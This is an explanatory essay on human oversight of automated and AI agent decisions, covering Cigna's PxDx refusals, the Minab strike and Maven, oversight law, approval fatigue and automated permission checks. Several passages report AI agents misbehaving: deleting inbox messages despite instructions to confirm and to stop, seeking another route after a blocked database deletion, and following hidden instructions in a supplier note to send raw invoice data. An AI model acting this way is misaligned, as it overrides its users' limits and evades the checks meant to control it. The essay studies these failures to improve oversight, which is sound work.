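Wrongly approving a gun licence, or a loan that the borrower can't repay, may do more damage than wrongly refusing one. An organisation should therefore work out whether approval or refusal could harm someone in a way they can't undo, and require a person to decide before it gives that answer.

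### Treatment, payments, records, dismissal and networks

Keeping a decision with people still requires choosing which person makes it. The patient should decide whether to end a treatment where possible, or else someone who can speak for her, with doctors advising on what the treatment can still achieve. An agent could summarise the medical record and the outcomes of similar patients. It might also help when the patient can no longer speak. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explored how people experience an AI agent that makes such decisions in advance care planning, where they set out their wishes for future treatment. It says research on using AI systems as proxies is at an early stage. A record of what the patient told an agent last year could be valuable evidence of her wishes, but letting the agent infer from it what she would want now would be much riskier.

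The £400,000 payment is simpler, because someone can check it. If the supplier changed its bank details last week, the approver can ring the supplier on a number she already had. She shouldn't use the number on the invoice, since a forger would have supplied that too. Without such a check, her approval adds little beyond a delay.

The organisation can make the deletion of old records reversible. If the agent moves files to an archive that keeps them for 90 days, a mistake is easy to repair, and a person can audit a sample before the archive empties. Only permanent deletion then needs approval beforehand. Many other actions can be made reversible in a similar way. Delaying outgoing letters by an hour would give staff time to stop a wrong one, and would take far less work than having someone read each letter.

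An agent that helps with a dismissal should only gather evidence. Even so, it can influence the decision through what it gathers. If a manager asks it for examples of missed deadlines, it may not mention that the employee was covering the work of two colleagues. She should also ask for evidence in his favour, and hear from him directly before she decides.

During a cyberattack, malicious software can spread through a network faster than anyone can read an alert. Suppose a hospital lets its agent disconnect any laptop that shows signs of infection. If the agent wrongly disconnects 40 laptops overnight, staff can reconnect them by morning. But shutting down the whole network would cut doctors off from patient records, so a false alarm could hurt someone. The hospital might have the agent call the manager on duty and shut down the network on its own only if nobody answers within five minutes.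 An online shop could reasonably let its agent shut down the network without calling anyone, because a shutdown would lose sales but endanger nobody. In both cases, people set the agent's rules weeks before the attack, when they had time to think.

### What professionals want to keep

In November 2026, the AI research institute Ai2 published *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences about where they would welcome agents and what safeguards they would need. The scientists were happy to hand over time-consuming work such as processing large datasets, writing code, documenting procedures and repetitive administration, but they wanted to keep the ability to check the work and vouch for it. Several compared AI-generated answers with the original publications instead of trusting summaries. Ai2 groups their concerns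 under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency, and notes that these go beyond whether an answer is correct.

The scientists in Ai2's study disagreed about which research tasks to give AI. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that a biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist saw potential in automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some scientists welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness if a reviewer used AI on someone else's unpublished work. The task is much the same in both cases, but only a paper's author can accept those risks.

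Ai2 calls the study exploratory, and the 17 came from a network it had built through earlier surveys, so they aren't a representative sample of scientists. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey of 289 US adults who had used AI, also found that people want to share work with AI more than hand it over. Only 15% of responses favoured automating an entire task, and 16% favoured automating none of it. Respondents wanted the most automation for travel and communication, and the least for mental health and emotional support. Professional tasks were towards the lower end. Respondents trusted a team of people and AI about as much as a human worker, and both more than an AI agent alone. But when they described in their own words how the AI should work, only about 9% of the answers explicitly included a right to review, approve or overrule it.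 People may take that right for granted, or they may not think about it until something goes wrong.

The scientists also kept some work so that people would learn from it, a reason none of the six questions covers. An early-career biologist limited AI use while acquiring skills to pass on to future students, and another researcher doubted that a correct result was enough if the person responsible had learned nothing from producing it. EconoTimes adds that an experienced scientist might save time by automating a familiar procedure that a trainee would benefit from doing alone. A laboratory that sorted its work only by the six questions would give a routine, easily checked analysis to an agent, even if its newest doctoral student had never done one.

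## What makes human sign-off more than a formality

An organisation that leaves a decision with a person still has to make sure that she can exercise that authority. Ruth Pell's caseworker had the right to reject the refusal and a button for doing so, but she would probably have approved it anyway. The earlier test for who decides was whether a person could have chosen otherwise. For a supervisor, it also matters whether she was alert enough to do so and whether she wanted to.

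### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight mainly as a way to reduce risk. They argue that a supervisor is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power is an overseer's ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much she needs depends on the job. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it might be enough that she can disregard the ranking and report the fault. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option". Pell's caseworker would have the same problem if the "reject" button sent the claim back to the same agent, which then drafted the same refusal.

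Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognize a risk and what would avert it. The caseworker needs the payslip and the rule on arrears, but she doesn't need to understand language models. Without the payslip and the rule, she could only guess when to use her power to reject.

Self-control is an overseer's ability to choose any course open to her and follow it through. Exhaustion or boredom can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of driverless vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person can't help losing concentration. A caseworker on her seventieth claim of the day may miss the line for arrears on a payslip, even though she has it open and knows the rule.

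An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their proper weight. The obvious failure is bad faith, as when a racist overrides a ranking that favours applicants of colour, but conflicting duties are probably more common. A recruiter who must correct unfairness in a shortlist and also invite only the strongest candidates may find that the two duties conflict. If Pell's council paid a bonus for every claim cleared, a caseworker might notice that May looked odd and approve the refusal anyway. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with ill intentions, but suggests that a motivating and satisfying job makes good intentions more likely.

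The definition is deliberately loose, with words such as "sufficient" and "fitting", and Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree without saying how much is enough. Any mistake a supervisor misses can also be explained afterwards as a sign that some condition was not met. The conditions are therefore more useful for finding what a job lacks than for predicting how many errors the supervisor will catch, which an organisation has to measure.

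### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checks whether the patient's condition is on Cigna's list of accepted conditions for the test or treatment claimed. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor, who signs the refusal. PxDx is much simpler than an AI agent, but the doctors have the same job as Pell's caseworker.

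In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The figures came from internal records that ProPublica had reviewed with The Capitol Forum. At that rate, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total, enough to give two minutes to one claim in a hundred and no time to the rest. One former Cigna doctor described signing 50 refusals in ten seconds.

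Cigna disputes this account. It called the article "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says the process speeds up the approval of covered services, and that its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information from the claim before they approve a refusal. Cigna also points out that the reviews happen after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether a patient receives care.

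If ProPublica's account is right, the doctors had power, at least on paper, because a refusal needed their signature. They mainly lacked access to information, since former employees said they saw no patient records. To judge a claim, they would have needed both the file and more than 1.2 seconds. Self-control was also missing, because nobody can concentrate on 50 claims in ten seconds. As for intentions, each doctor received a monthly scorecard that showed how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

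Cigna's best defence is that there was little for the doctors to find. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, maintained that it cheaply identified claims that Cigna had a right to deny. ProPublica's report doesn't give the share of refusals that were wrong. If the list were always right, a careful doctor would have reached the same answers more slowly. But a refusal on grounds of medical necessity is a judgement about a patient, and a list that omits her history will sometimes be wrong. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although the purpose of the test was to detect one. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test. The second doctor had evidently consulted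 some records, so access to records wasn't enough in that case.

Cost may explain why the sign-off stayed so cursory. According to former executives, processing a refusal in the ordinary way can cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If doctors had properly reviewed each claim, Cigna would have spent more on them than it saved. It also expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so few mistakes would be challenged.

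No court has decided whether any of this was unlawful. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the main claim for benefits, partly because the plaintiffs couldn't point to anything in their health plans that required Cigna to cover the tests. He let two other claims proceed, one for breach of Cigna's duty to its members and one under the state's unfair competition law. At that stage, a judge considers only whether a claim is plausible, as Courthouse News explains. The judge also removed three plaintiffs whose insurance claims, according to Cigna, had never gone through PxDx. A fourth left the case in August 2026, and two remain (*Joint Stipulation*, 2026). Later that month, the parties proposed a schedule for arguing until March 2027 over whether those two can sue on behalf of everyone affected (*Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines*, 2026). An earlier order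 had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) gives a toll of more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. In March, the chair of a United Nations fact-finding mission put the toll at more than 168, according to UN News (2026).

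Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the neighbouring military base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. American forces were using the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer as saying that Maven combined radar, satellite, drone and other data into one picture of the battlefield and proposed which unit should strike a target and with what weapons.

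Most of the remaining details come from unnamed officials, who spoke to Bloomberg for an investigation that Torpey summarises. They said US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Staff entered it into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. According to these officials, some users expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them. The analyst's software was not linked to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders.

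People still dispute who and what was at fault. President Trump initially blamed Iran, and Washington has not publicly accepted responsibility. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. Members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation in July, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. Officials said in September that the Pentagon's report had been all but complete for months, but it had not been published.

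Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its product caused the mistake, according to Torpey. Anthropic's model Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what role Claude had played in the strike (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). He may not be able to find out. When asked about a different strike, a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether it had relied on AI (Airwars, 2026, *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?*).

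Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes reviewers with outdated information who had little reason to doubt the target. This is compatible with the previous account, because a human error can be a mistaken belief about software, such as an officer assuming that it checks the age of its records when it doesn't. It is more useful to ask which of the four conditions failed than whether humans or AI were to blame.

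Under US doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike, so the commander had the power to take the school off the list. But if the officials are right, the people who approved the target didn't have access to the 2019 note, and some of them misunderstood what Maven did. The need to understand what a system does is easy to overlook, because a supervisor who wrongly believes that somebody else is checking has no reason to look.

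Self-control is harder to judge from outside. More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though many people shared the work. Bloomberg's sources said the pace left less time for extra confirmation. It is also unclear whether anyone used target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, for Minab.

A reviewer's intentions depend on the role as well as the person. Nobody has suggested that the people who reviewed the Minab site before the strike wanted to hit a school, but they had a list to complete. None of the specialists in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut that staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and the team at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had gone from ten people to one.

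After the strike, Palantir reportedly added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have already caught some anomalies. The features improve access, but they also give users a better reason to hold the belief that misled them in February, so users will need to know which errors the new check misses.

### What the rules ask of a supervisor

Laws and official guidance mostly address power and access. The table compares five of them.

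| Rule | Conditions it secures | Conditions it neglects |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 4, 14 and 26 | Power, and most of access | Self-control in part, intentions almost entirely |
| UK data protection law | Power and access, mainly through the regulator's guidance | Self-control and intentions |
| California's SB 1120 | Power, and access to the patient's history | Self-control and intentions |
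| US Defense Directive 3000.09 | Power over the weapon, and knowledge of how it works | Knowledge of the target, and self-control under time pressure |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | None by force of law; it recommends power, access and some support for self-control | Intentions |

**The EU AI Act** divides responsibility for human oversight between developers and deployers. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include systems for assessing benefit claims, to build them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 4, as originally adopted, requires both to make sure, as far as they can, that their staff know enough about AI.

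Article 4 began to apply in February 2025, but the European Commission proposed later that year to shift the duty from companies to governments, so deployers should check its current wording. The high-risk duties were due in August 2026 but were postponed, and most companies will have to comply by December 2027, according to McClune's *AI's human in the loop means you* (2026). McClune complains that nobody says exactly how to comply or who the overseer should be.

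Sterz and colleagues compared the Act with their conditions and found that it covered power and access fairly well. It touches on self-control by asking overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but many other biases matter too, as does exhaustion. The Act has little that directly corresponds to intentions because it regulates behavior, although its fines give companies a motive to comply. Sterz and colleagues also noticed that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. That omission matters for Pell's claim, where the mistake was in the input figures.

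Mitchell and colleagues add that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do but largely leave open whether they realistically can do it at each decision. The "necessary support" required by Article 26 could arguably include enough time per case, but the Act doesn't specify how much.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Significant decisions of this kind carry safeguards much like the GDPR's, including human intervention on request. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, has long advised that reviewers need the authority and competence to override a recommendation, and should weigh all the available data. But a deployer avoids the safeguards if it can call its human review meaningful, so it has a reason to overstate how thorough a thin review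 is. The judges in the SCHUFA case worried about a similar loophole.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, seems to address the practice ProPublica reported. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may decide that care is not medically necessary, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Cigna, in its 2025 answer to the lawsuit, denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but that may matter less under SB 1120, which also covers "other software" tools. The law sets no minimum time for a review and no maximum number of refusals per doctor, and the reviewer may still work for the company that saves money by refusing. A physician whose work is tracked on a scorecard could therefore have the patient's full history but little time or independence to use it.

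The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for realistic testing, trained operators, interfaces they can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching a weapon on and off. People who use these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war. That requirement comes about as close to addressing users' intentions as any of these rules does.

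The directive covers autonomy in weapon systems, and it is doubtful how far it applies to a platform like Maven, which assembles intelligence and recommends targets. An officer can fully understand a missile and still have a seven-year-old picture of the building it will hit. The EU AI Act wouldn't fill the gap even for a European army, because it exempts systems used solely for military purposes. The duty most relevant to Minab predates both. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and the UN mission found that the United States had failed to do so.

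**Singapore's framework**, published in January 2026, is the only one of the five written for AI agents. It advises organisations to define checkpoints where an agent must stop for human approval, especially before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to make each request short and clear enough for the approver to follow. It also recommends training people to recognise common agent failures and regularly auditing whether the oversight works. Of the measures in the table, these audits come closest to testing self-control, since they could reveal approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes with many harmless requests. But the framework is voluntary, and an organisation whose scorecards reward speed has little reason to commission an audit that would show the problems with those scorecards.

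### Ben Green's objection

In 2022, Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway makes flawed systems look acceptable.

Research described earlier supports much of the first point. Most of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and the Greenfields analysts rarely noticed how far an agent had steered them. Sterz and colleagues also mention the irony that organisations often buy these systems because human judgement is imperfect, then appoint the same humans to catch the systems' mistakes.

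A promise of human oversight can also help a flawed system win approval before anyone has used it. Suppose a council is considering an agent that wrongly refuses one tenant in fifty. A councillor objects, and an official replies that a caseworker will have to approve every refusal. That may be enough to win the vote, even if nobody has asked how many wrong refusals a caseworker with four minutes per claim would catch. Without that promise, the council might have rejected the agent or made the supplier fix it.

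### The moral crumple zone

The arrangement also determines who gets the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a failure they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

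The best-known candidate is the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. The driver was streaming a television show on a phone while the car drove itself. Federal investigators named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and for doing too little about the complacency such a job produces. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. It isn't a pure case, because the driver had a working brake pedal and chose to watch the show. But Sterz and colleagues expect self-control to fail in this kind of situation, where a person sits alone for hours in a car that almost never needs help.

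Their account also explains why a crumple zone is wrong. They hold that power, access and self-control together make someone morally responsible, and that a responsible person who also has fitting intentions is an effective supervisor. Blaming a caseworker who lacked the payslip, or the time to open it, is therefore unkind and mistaken about who was responsible. An inquiry that stopped at the last officer to approve the Minab target would likewise miss the unconnected databases and the staffing cuts.

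In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without any meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had a meaningful choice, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. If supervisors at work feel the same, a law that holds them responsible without giving them control may not make them more careful.

### Proof first, or the duty as it stands

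Green proposes that institutions carry the burden instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the justification and could reject it.

For Pell's council, this would mean running the agent on past claims with known answers and having caseworkers review its decisions at the speed and workload they would face in practice. The council would measure how many wrong refusals they catch and how many correct ones they overturn, which are the two rates in the override condition. It might plant known errors in the work. An insurer in Cigna's position would have to show that a doctor who signs 50 refusals in ten seconds catches any mistakes.

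Such proof costs money and goes out of date. A small council may not handle enough claims to measure precisely how often a caseworker catches the agent's errors, and the developer may replace the underlying model a month later. Councils that use the same agent could share a trial, though their caseloads would have to be similar. Green's test is also stricter than the one most organisations apply to unaided officials, whose error rates they seldom measure. That might be a reason to measure officials' error rates both with and without the agent.

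The case for keeping a legal duty of oversight starts with evidence that people sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a US child welfare agency where a technical glitch had produced wrong risk scores for some of the families reported to it. The call workers didn't know about the glitch, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had information about each family from other sources. Pell's caseworker and Cigna's doctors, by ProPublica's account, did not have that kind of information in front of them. Sterz and colleagues cite this study as an example of people spotting an automated system's errors.

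A duty also gives the person affected something to enforce. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely partly on a California rule, older than SB 1120, that licensed physicians must make decisions about medical necessity. Without such a rule, an insurer could let the software refuse coverage, and a patient could not complain that a physician had signed the refusal too hastily. Articles 14 and 26 similarly require companies to provide a stop control and an overseer with authority. Green's evidence shows that these measures are not enough, but it does not show that they are useless.

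Green concludes that if oversight fails the test, the agency shouldn't rely on it to justify using the algorithm. His argument doesn't permit deployers to remove the person and keep the algorithm. A legislature could combine the two positions by keeping the oversight duty and requiring deployers to show that they have met it. The council would then have to publish the share of wrong refusals its caseworkers catch, and a low share would count against the managers who set the four-minute limit.

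## Approving an agent's actions while it works

An approval request is a point at which an agent waits for a person to permit an action. Ruth Pell's caseworker gets one per claim, for the letter, but many agents ask far more often. A coding agent may ask before it runs a command, changes a file or opens a web page, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the number of these decisions at dozens or hundreds a day per developer. Most of the evidence on approval requests comes from programming, where agents are most common.

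### From proposal to action

When an agent's language model proposes an action, such as sending a letter, the software harness around it first checks the proposal against a list of permission rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which deny rules come first and block an action regardless of the other rules. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and any other action waits for a person's approval. A council might allow its agent to read the earnings database, forbid it to delete a claim file, and write no rule for refusal letters, so a caseworker must approve each one. When the harness blocks an action, it notifies the agent, which usually tries something else.

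Telling the model to ask first doesn't have the same effect as a software rule that requires approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the model to interpret, and no software rule prevented it from deleting messages without her approval.

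A rule also works only if the software can determine what an action will do. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an agent asks to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but a person who approves it permits whatever code the script contains, and a standing rule that allows all such scripts permits almost anything.

### Plans, single actions and finished batches

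A plan shows the supervisor how the agent understands the task. If Pell's agent had submitted a plan to average her last three monthly totals, a caseworker who knew the rule on arrears could have objected before the agent opened a file. But a plan contains no results, and the agent may depart from it. Plans seem to get more scrutiny than single actions. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. That may be partly because a plan is easier to disagree with. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because an agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

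A request to approve a single action shows what the agent is about to do, but usually not what led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is ordinary, so only someone who knows how the agent built the file can see the problem.

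Reviewing a finished batch, such as 50 drafted letters, lets the supervisor see all the results and compare cases. This suits work that takes effect only after she approves it. It doesn't protect against harmful actions the agent took along the way, because an agent can delete data or expose a password without leaving any sign in the finished work.

Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen helps people judge single actions. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. When the screen showed a short description of the action, people approved 55% of the unsafe requests. When it showed the exact details, the original instruction and a log of earlier steps, they approved 32.5%. Another screen presented the same facts as the log but stated the combined effect in one place, and people approved 24.2%. This last improvement could be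 due to chance, so the safer conclusion is that reviewers need to see the history, whatever the layout.

The fuller screen also led people to reject more harmless requests (14%, compared with 8% on the plain screen) and raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33. Suppose 8 of a council's 400 daily requests are unsafe. At these rates, the fuller screen would stop about 6 of them instead of 4, and wrongly reject about 56 harmless ones instead of 33. That's a good trade if a wrong rejection only means the agent has to try again, while an unsafe action violates a tenant's privacy. But half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, which would have kept them alert.

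### Approval fatigue

A high approval rate is weak evidence of approval fatigue, in which reviewers become less attentive after many harmless requests. Claude Code's users accepted 93% of requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and the company's August 2026 figure was 97%. If 97% of the requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would have approved 97% too. Distinguishing an attentive reviewer from a fatigued one requires seeing how they respond to requests known to be dangerous.

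In a test arranged by Anthropic, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and, partway through, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so attention fell. But even early in a session, about five in six testers failed to reject the command, which fatigue within the session can't explain. They may already have had a habit of clicking "approve", or cared little about a test environment that wasn't theirs.

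Wu and colleagues found a similar gap among working developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. So did 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. The type most commonly approved this way was access to the internet or other outside services (36% of developers), and the least common was reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

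The 61% figure is self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable, so the figure isn't an error rate. Other results in the survey are more worrying. Developers who worked on systems that could cause physical, medical or operational harm if they failed approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did. Among developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Training that only warns people about the risks may therefore achieve little.

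The decline also shows over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to open-source projects. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote fewer comments. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period. The agents may have improved, which would justify some of the rise.

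Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point turned off permission checks or told the software to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, 80 of which involved automatic approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. A user who is offered "always allow" after the tenth request may accept only because they are tired, and that choice then becomes a permanent rule.

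Experienced users seem to approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that, in usage data Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News adds that the share passed 40% by the time users reached 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from about 5% of turns to 9%. Anthropic cautions, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that the product asked for manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have been changing a setting they had never wanted. Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes going the wrong way, but it can't prevent a deletion that takes a second.

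### Amazon's argument

Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer in Amazon's security organisation, argues that people can't review repeated approval requests well for long. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Brandwine compares reviewers to emergency room nurses, who answer every alarm on the first day but miss a real one after weeks of false alarms. Brandwine says people reviewing agents also start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job".

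Amazon's alternative is what Brandwine calls "accountability end to end". Every agent has its own identity, logs record which person it acted for, and whoever deployed it is accountable for any outage it causes. To prevent damage, Amazon relies on software limits: a fixed ban on destructive actions, a maximum set of privileges for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task.

Brandwine offers experience and analogy, not measurements, but Anthropic's test points the same way. Both companies sell agents and gain when customers leave them running. The argument against approvals is strong when one person must approve hundreds of actions a day, but much weaker when she is asked only twice. Accountability also starts only after the damage, and it is fair only if the accountable person can change the agent's permissions. Otherwise she is in Elish's moral crumple zone. *re:Invent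 2025*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends starting with high oversight and moving towards autonomy as a system matures, so AWS isn't advising customers to skip approvals.

### How many requests a person can review

Suppose a council's agents make 400 approval requests a day and a proper check takes four minutes. Checking them all takes about 27 hours a day. If a caseworker can do five hours of careful checking a day, the council needs six caseworkers. One person working an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds per request, but the records would still show 400 human approvals.

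If the council instead escalates one request in ten, the remaining 40 take two hours and 40 minutes, which one person can manage alongside other work. But they won't arrive evenly. If 20 are waiting at nine o'clock because the agents ran overnight, she reaches the last one after an hour and a quarter. And if the council doubles its use of agents, the requests will again take her more than five hours.

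This estimate depends on the assumption that each request takes four minutes. At the pace of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers on the fuller screen, 400 requests would take under four hours. But the volunteers only had to compare an action with an instruction, while a caseworker checking Pell's income has to open payslips and redo a sum. A council should measure how long it takes to find the mistakes it cares about before deciding how many requests to send anyone.

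The other 360 requests go ahead without a person, so something else has to make them safe.

### Alternatives to asking

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions tiered by risk | Types of action already known to be risky | Harm that depends on details or earlier steps | Writing and updating the rules |
| Actions the agent is unable to take | Every attempt by the closed route | Harm done with the tools that remain | Useful work the agent can no longer do |
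| Automated pre-checks | Many risky actions that no rule lists | Wrong facts, and misread wishes | Computing, and some harmless actions blocked |
| Undo and staged release | Mistakes that surface in time | Silent errors, and effects nobody can recall | Delay, storage and someone to look |
| Limits on each reviewer's load | Mistakes a tired reviewer would overlook | Mistakes the request doesn't reveal | More reviewers or longer queues |

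With tiered permissions, it matters who writes the rules. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about. They blocked about 40% of all out-of-scope actions, compared with 60% for a group that had no rules and reviewed each action individually. Perhaps having set rules made people feel protected. Part of the rule-setting group joined later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a deployer who wants standing rules to decide which actions go ahead should probably write them itself and use "ask"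 sparingly. Wu and colleagues likewise advise teams to agree on permissions together, because habits vary so much between developers.

Taking an ability away is the only one of these safeguards that doesn't need a person or a model to make a judgement at the moment of action. However, it takes upkeep. Anthropic describes its sandbox, an isolated environment for the agent, as safe but demanding, because someone has to configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Blocking one way to do something may also leave others open. Brandwine describes agents that are asked to upgrade a database and fixate on deleting and recreating it. When they are refused permission, they look for another way to do the same thing. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live system gave "dramatically better results", but an explanation can fail like any other instruction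 to the model.

Automated pre-checks now handle most approvals in Claude Code. In August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions now start in it on every plan. A second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reconsiders them. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second stage cut wrongly blocked actions from 8.5% to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person for approval.

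The automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers saw. The testers stopped only six that it had let through, so using both would have raised the total to just under 90%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model did the grading.

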